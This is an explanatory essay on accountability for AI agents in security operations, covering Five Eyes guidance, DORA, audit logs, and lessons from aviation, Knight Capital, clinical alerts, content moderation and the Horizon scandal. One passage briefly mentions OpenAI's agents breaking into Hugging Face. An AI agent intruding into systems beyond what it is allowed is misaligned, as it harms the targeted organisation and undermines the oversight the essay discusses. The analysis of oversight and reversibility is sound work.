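In May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend requiring human approval for high-impact actions and assigning responsibility for errors.

Taken literally, the agencies' guidance would rule out letting an agent isolate an important server on its own, though DORA accepts automatic isolation as a technique. DORA covers any automated mechanism, including a simple rule, while the guidance addresses agents built on language models. A bank could follow both by letting a tested rule isolate machines in an emergency and limiting the agent to recommendations.

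The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when the agent needs approval. They would presumably object to the design by Fatouros and colleagues in which the main agent chooses the approval tier. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. Their advice that agents stop and escalate uncertain cases is harder to apply to ransomware.

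The Australian Signals Directorate issued a further statement on 24 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It recommends that organisations make sure they can review, audit and, where necessary, reverse AI-driven actions. The statement also describes agents as potentially powerful tools for defenders and suggests starting with lower-risk uses before expanding their autonomy. It does not specify how quickly an organisation should be able to reverse an action or how to test that it can.

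Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) name auditability as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The principles appear in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Auditability is grouped under design and development, which suggests that developers should build it in before anyone uses the agent. Other principles cover interruptibility and human oversight, but none specifically covers reversing an agent's actions.

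The Consensus describes itself as scientific rather than "a policy document" and notes that the practices behind its ten principles vary in maturity. Unlike the GDPR, neither the Consensus nor the agencies' guidance is legally binding. But several EU laws require "appropriate" security, and an authority could cite official guidance when deciding what was appropriate. A company could also make either document binding on a vendor by copying it into a contract.

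### A complete log of a bad decision

An organisation can meet a record-keeping duty by recording a bad decision completely and accurately. For each event, PCI DSS requires the user's identity, the type of event, the time, whether it succeeded, where it originated and what it affected. In the migration case, the log could meet this requirement by recording that agent account soc-agent-3 issued a command from the SOC's network at 02:14 that successfully isolated server APP-07. That record would not show that the agent had never searched the change calendar.

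Retention rules have the same limitation. A SOC could meet them by keeping a complete log for 12 months, whether it used the best or the worst triage design that Tsegai and colleagues tested, even though the log from the worst design would contain many more wrongful closures.

An auditor who checks only whether records exist will not learn whether the decisions were right. If the auditor samples 50 closures and finds a signed, timestamped entry for each, that is evidence only of record-keeping. To learn whether the closures were right, somebody has to re-examine the evidence or test the agent on attacks with known answers. Records of human approval have the same limit. For example, a log showing that an analyst clicked "approve" within ten seconds of every request proves that the approvals took place but suggests that nobody read the requests.

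Some laws go further than record-keeping. After a major incident disrupts a financial firm's core activities, DORA requires a review of the causes and whether the response was effective, including how promptly staff responded to alerts. Regulation 2024/2690 requires monitoring that minimises false negatives. Both give authorities a reason to ask about the quality of decisions, but neither sets a maximum miss rate or requires a SOC to check a random sample of closed alerts.

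The DORA review also depends on somebody discovering the incident. If an agent wrongly dismisses an attack and nobody notices, the firm could keep a complete, tamper-protected record of the closure for the whole retention period, then delete it on schedule without ever conducting the review.

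## How do other high-stakes fields handle the same problem?

Other fields have had to decide who keeps the records of an automated system, who may stop it and who may object to its decisions. Aviation, securities trading, medicine, content moderation and public accounting have each focused on a different part of the problem, and some of the most useful lessons come from their failures.

### Recorders in aircraft and cars

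Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions, usually for the last 25 hours of operation. The cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's conversation and other cockpit sounds. After a serious accident, a government investigation agency takes charge of both, so the airline does not control the evidence about its own conduct. International rules define the agency's purpose as preventing further accidents, not assigning blame. In the United States, the agency may publish a transcript of the relevant parts of a voice recording, but not the audio.

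Independent custody of records works only if the records still exist. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it in time after the landing, so it recorded over the emergency. Many newer aircraft have recorders that keep 25 hours. A SOC that relies on somebody to suspend log deletion after an incident can lose evidence the same way.

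Cars need a different kind of record because control can pass between a person and the software during a journey. An ordinary crash recorder captures a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking. It holds the data in temporary memory and continually updates it, according to EU technical rules on EUR-Lex. The data helps explain how a car crashed but may not establish whether the driver or the software was in control.

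UN Regulation 157 therefore requires a second recorder in cars with automated lane keeping, which can steer, brake and accelerate without the driver's constant attention. This recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), logs events such as when the driver switches on automated lane keeping, when the car asks the driver to take over, and when an emergency manoeuvre starts. According to Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, the UN working group on recorders wants data that can establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the driver and the automated system.

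The recorder's data can also help decide who should pay for a crash. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the UN working party on automated vehicles accepted this use but agreed that it was not the main purpose. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* lists emerging requirements for the data, including a defined retention period, protection against tampering, and secure retrieval by authorised parties in a standard format. National law largely determines who may access the data.

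A standard format would be useful in security, where each vendor decides what its agent records. A SOC could require every product to log when the agent had authority to act, when it asked for help and when a person took over. In the migration case, these logs would show who was responsible at 02:21, when the customer portal began to fail. They would not show why the agent mistook the migration for ransomware, just as a log of control changes does not show what a car's cameras captured.

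UN regulators are extending the use of data storage systems for automated driving beyond lane keeping. They endorsed general guidance in June 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)*, 2025), and the working group has since moved that guidance into annexes of the planned regulations on automated driving.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The error lasted about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the failure in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

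Knight's order router split large customer orders into smaller ones. Its servers still contained a function called Power Peg, which the company had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares it had already traded for a customer. Power Peg needed that count to stop at the right time, but nobody tested the function after the change.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight's procedures did not require anybody to check the work. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg. When orders using the switch arrived on 1 August, the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, at a rate of about 1,500 trades a second.

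Knight had installed the code in stages, starting on 27 July. But a staged release reveals a fault only if something triggers it, and the stock exchange programme that used the switch did not begin until 1 August. A simple comparison of the software on all eight servers would have revealed the mistake.

Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before trading began or used them to find the fault afterwards.

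Senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, raised no automatic alert and fell behind when trading was heavy. Nothing connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning. If the position had grown at a steady rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered within a second.

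The first repair attempt made things worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so incoming orders activated Power Peg on those servers too. The older version had been safe only as long as no orders used the switch. A SOC that returns an agent to last month's version could have the same problem if the agent's tools or data have changed since.

### Limits, shutdowns and cancelled trades

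US rules already required brokers to prevent this kind of failure. Since July 2011, Rule 15c3-5 has required pre-trade controls, which check orders before they reach the market. The controls must block orders with an unreasonable price or size, apparent duplicates, and any order that would take the firm over its total financial limits.

Knight had several such controls, but most checked orders before they entered the router, so they could not catch errors that the router introduced. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on the router's output, such as a comparison between the orders that entered and those that left. One price control applied to the output, but it allowed movements of up to 9.5% and did not cover orders like the 212 that caused the losses.

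A SOC should therefore place its final limit as close as possible to the action. If the limit counts isolations in the agent's planning software, a later fault could still send the same isolation command to hundreds of computers. A limit in the endpoint tool would count the commands that arrived.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, although other parts of the firm had automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies. Its engineers tried to find the cause while the router kept trading. The SEC concluded that the engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. For a SOC, this means the person on duty should be able to stop the agent at a specified warning sign without first explaining the fault.

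Knight's compliance reviews had missed these weaknesses. Before the rule took effect, staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when another of its systems used leftover test data to quote prices. The company changed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. A SOC would make the same mistake if it responded to the migration case by connecting one change calendar without checking what other information its agents lacked.

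Exchanges can cancel some erroneous trades, but only under rules they have set in advance. A firm normally has to ask within 30 minutes, and the trade's price must differ from a reference price by at least a set percentage. That percentage was 30% for an event that affected as many stocks as Knight Capital's trading error. The New York Stock Exchange therefore cancelled trades in only six stocks, even though prices moved by more than 10% in 37 of the stocks where Knight did most of the trading.

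This result was hard on Knight, but cancelling all the trades would have harmed others. Someone who sold shares to Knight at 9:40 might have used the money to buy something else at 9:45. If the exchange cancelled the first trade, the second would remain, and the seller could lose money because of Knight's mistake. With a fixed threshold, traders know early whether they can rely on a trade.

A SOC could similarly decide before an incident who may release an isolated server, what evidence they need and how quickly they must decide. That would reduce arguments during the incident. But stopping the agent during a real ransomware attack may let the damage grow, whereas a broker that stops trading loses business and may still hold bad investments but stops adding to them.

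### Overridden drug alerts

Prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unsuitable doses. Clinicians can override most of these warnings and often do. Nanji and colleagues, in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), found that clinicians in a US hospital network overrode about half of the alerts. Reviewers examined a sample of these overrides and judged about half appropriate.

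These results suggest that clinicians wrongly overrode roughly a quarter of all alerts, although a wrong override does not necessarily harm the patient. The rate varied widely by type of alert. Reviewers accepted most overrides of allergy warnings but few of warnings about doses for patients with poor kidney function. The study is old and covers one network, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere.

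A hospital cannot tell from the override rate alone whether the software or the clinicians are at fault. If clinicians override 90% of allergy warnings and nearly all those overrides are appropriate, the hospital should improve the warnings. The problem is more serious if they override only 30% of kidney warnings but are wrong to do so in most cases. A SOC needs to make the same distinction when analysts reject an agent's proposals, which requires someone other than those analysts to review a sample of the cases.

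Hospital audit trails can support reviews of clinical decisions. They typically record who opened a patient's file and when, and many prescribing systems also store the alert, the clinician's response and a reason chosen from a menu. These records do not show whether the clinician read the alert, and a busy clinician may choose "will monitor" because it is the first option on the list.

A reviewer can test that reason by checking whether the doctor later ordered the blood test that monitoring would require. The same method would work in a SOC. If an analyst releases a server and cites "approved maintenance", software can check whether the change calendar lists the work. If it doesn't, the analyst may still be right, but the case deserves a second look.

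Clinicians' habit of clicking past software warnings resembles the approval fatigue of people who supervise AI agents, except that clinicians click to dismiss a warning rather than to approve a proposed action.

### Appeals against content moderation

Online platforms remove far more posts than people could review, so automated systems make many of the decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge them. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it generally has to tell the user what it did, which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to appeal.

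Online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, must also accept free complaints for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and platforms cannot leave this entirely to software. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified body outside the platform, but its decision does not bind either side. Users can also go to court.

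The right to complain also covers people who reported a post that the platform then left online. In security, a similar right could help catch wrongly closed cases. Suppose an employee reports a suspicious email and the agent closes the case as harmless. If the employee receives a reason and a way to disagree, she can point out that the supplier named in the email went out of business last year. Software raises most of the alerts that are wrongly closed, so those alerts have no reporter who could object.

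Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse a decision. The reversal rate can be far from the true error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose a platform removes 1 million posts and 5% of the removals are wrong. If 20% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and 1% of the others do, the platform receives 10,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones. With perfect reviewers, it would reverse about 51% of the appealed decisions, roughly ten times the true error rate.

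The reversal rate could also be lower than the error rate if users whose posts were wrongly removed give up while persistent spammers appeal every decision. Reviewers also make mistakes, and they may reverse a decision because the user supplied information that the software could not have had. A high reversal rate therefore shows that appeals are worth having, but it cannot replace a random check of decisions that nobody challenged.

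A locked-out employee needs a similar notice. Platforms can usually explain a removal with little risk, but telling an intruder which login looked suspicious would help them avoid detection next time.

### The presumption that Horizon was right

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. The subpostmasters who ran many of those branches under contract had to make up losses for which they were responsible. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded payment and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

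Some of the missing money had never existed, but the Post Office asserted in each case that the loss was real and that Horizon's data was wholly reliable (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). The inquiry found that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses. Some employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, but the Post Office maintained what the inquiry calls a "fiction" that its data was always accurate.

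English law made the data harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors could use a computer record only if they met conditions meant to show that the computer had worked properly. The Post Office complained that prosecutions might fail on these technical requirements, according to the Law Gazette. Parliament repealed them, and courts instead presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

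An accused person could in theory rebut the presumption but rarely had the evidence. In a briefing on a later court judgment, the Post Office acknowledged that it had reports and data that subpostmasters could not see. The only record of keystrokes was in audit data that the Post Office could request from Fujitsu.

Suppose a subpostmaster entered a £2,000 payment once and Horizon recorded it twice, making the branch appear £2,000 short. The keystroke record might prove her right, but she would need the Post Office, which was accusing her of theft, to request it. She would also have no reason to know whether other branches had reported the same fault.

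The records could contain errors, and they could also be altered. The High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6)* (2019) decided the technical questions in a case that 555 claimants brought jointly. According to the Post Office's own summary of the judgment, there was a "material risk" that bugs had caused shortfalls in branches, and Fujitsu could edit branch data remotely under "inadequate" controls. An accurate history of those edits would have been at least as important as the final balance.

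*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, argues that Horizon's unreliability would not have come to light without the group case, because earlier challenges had failed to overcome the presumption. A group could pay for experts and compare many branches, which a single subpostmaster with one unexplained shortfall could not do.

The Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose evidence properly also contributed, and changing the presumption would not have stopped people from withholding documents. But the presumption made such failures more damaging, because the accused had to find a fault before the court would question the computer.

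Repairing even part of the harm has taken decades. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed many of the convictions at once, because individual appeals were too slow. By 30 September 2026, compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Compensation cannot restore the years that people spent in prison or in debt, and the Postal Museum's *Post Office Horizon Scandal* reports that the inquiry linked at least 13 suicides to the scandal.

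The British government asked for views on the presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The presumption was still in force when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform after that consultation. American courts are debating a related rule, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would require some machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony when no expert presents it. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that critics expect the rule to require expensive experts and so favour richer litigants. In June 2026, the responsible committee sent the proposed rule back for revision.

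A SOC can repeat the mistake of the Horizon case on a smaller scale whenever it uses its records to accuse somebody. Suppose an agent reports that an employee copied 3,000 customer files, and the employee says a backup program did it under her account. Her employer should not treat the agent's report as proof. She, or an independent expert acting for her, needs to see the original logs, the agent's known faults and a list of everyone who could use the account or change the records.

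### What transfers to security

The comparison with driving is the most developed, because Kang and colleagues built their framework on it. They identify three limits to the comparison. Damage from an automated defence can spread across many customers and providers, whereas a car crash happens in one place. Each decision may also depend on a long chain of software and services from different suppliers. And attackers may target the logs and safety controls themselves.

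Attackers are the most serious difference. Aircraft investigators sometimes deal with sabotage, but they can normally assume that nobody forged the altitude readings during the flight. A SOC cannot assume this about its logs, even if an independent custodian holds them.

Decisions are also harder to reverse when the harm spreads across several organizations. If an agent wrongly revokes credentials at a login provider, it may stop programs at several other companies. An exchange can cancel both sides of a trade under one rulebook, but no single body can order all these companies to restore their systems.

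Secrecy limits how much one organisation can learn from another. Air accident agencies publish detailed reports so that other airlines can avoid the same failure, but attackers might learn from a public report on a wrongly closed alert which activity the agent ignores. A trusted body could collect full reports in confidence and publish the general lessons once vendors have fixed the faults. Many organisations would take part only if the law or their contracts required it.

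| Arrangement | How a SOC could use it | What does not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent custody of records, from aviation | Send copies immediately to a custodian that neither the agent nor its administrators control | An intruder may falsify the records before they leave |
| A standard record of who was in control, from driving | Log each transfer of authority between agent and analyst in a common format | Several providers may control parts of one response |
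| Automatic limits and shutdowns, from trading | Block excessive actions in the tools that carry them out | Stopping the agent may leave a real attack running, and attackers may trigger the limit deliberately |
| Pre-agreed powers to reverse, from trading | Decide in advance who may release a server or account, on what evidence and by when | A quick reversal may let an attacker back in, and no single authority covers every provider |
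| Independent review of overrides, from medicine | Have a second analyst judge a sample and check the stated reasons against later events | Nobody may know for months whether the activity was an attack |
| A route to object, from content moderation | Give affected people a short reason and a way to appeal without the locked account | The person who objects may be the attacker, and a missed attack often has nobody to complain about it |
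| Access to evidence for the accused, which Horizon's victims lacked | Let the person or an independent expert examine original logs and known faults | Some details may have to remain confidential to protect detection methods |
| Public accident reports, from aviation | Share causes and repairs through a trusted body | Full publication could help attackers and expose customers |
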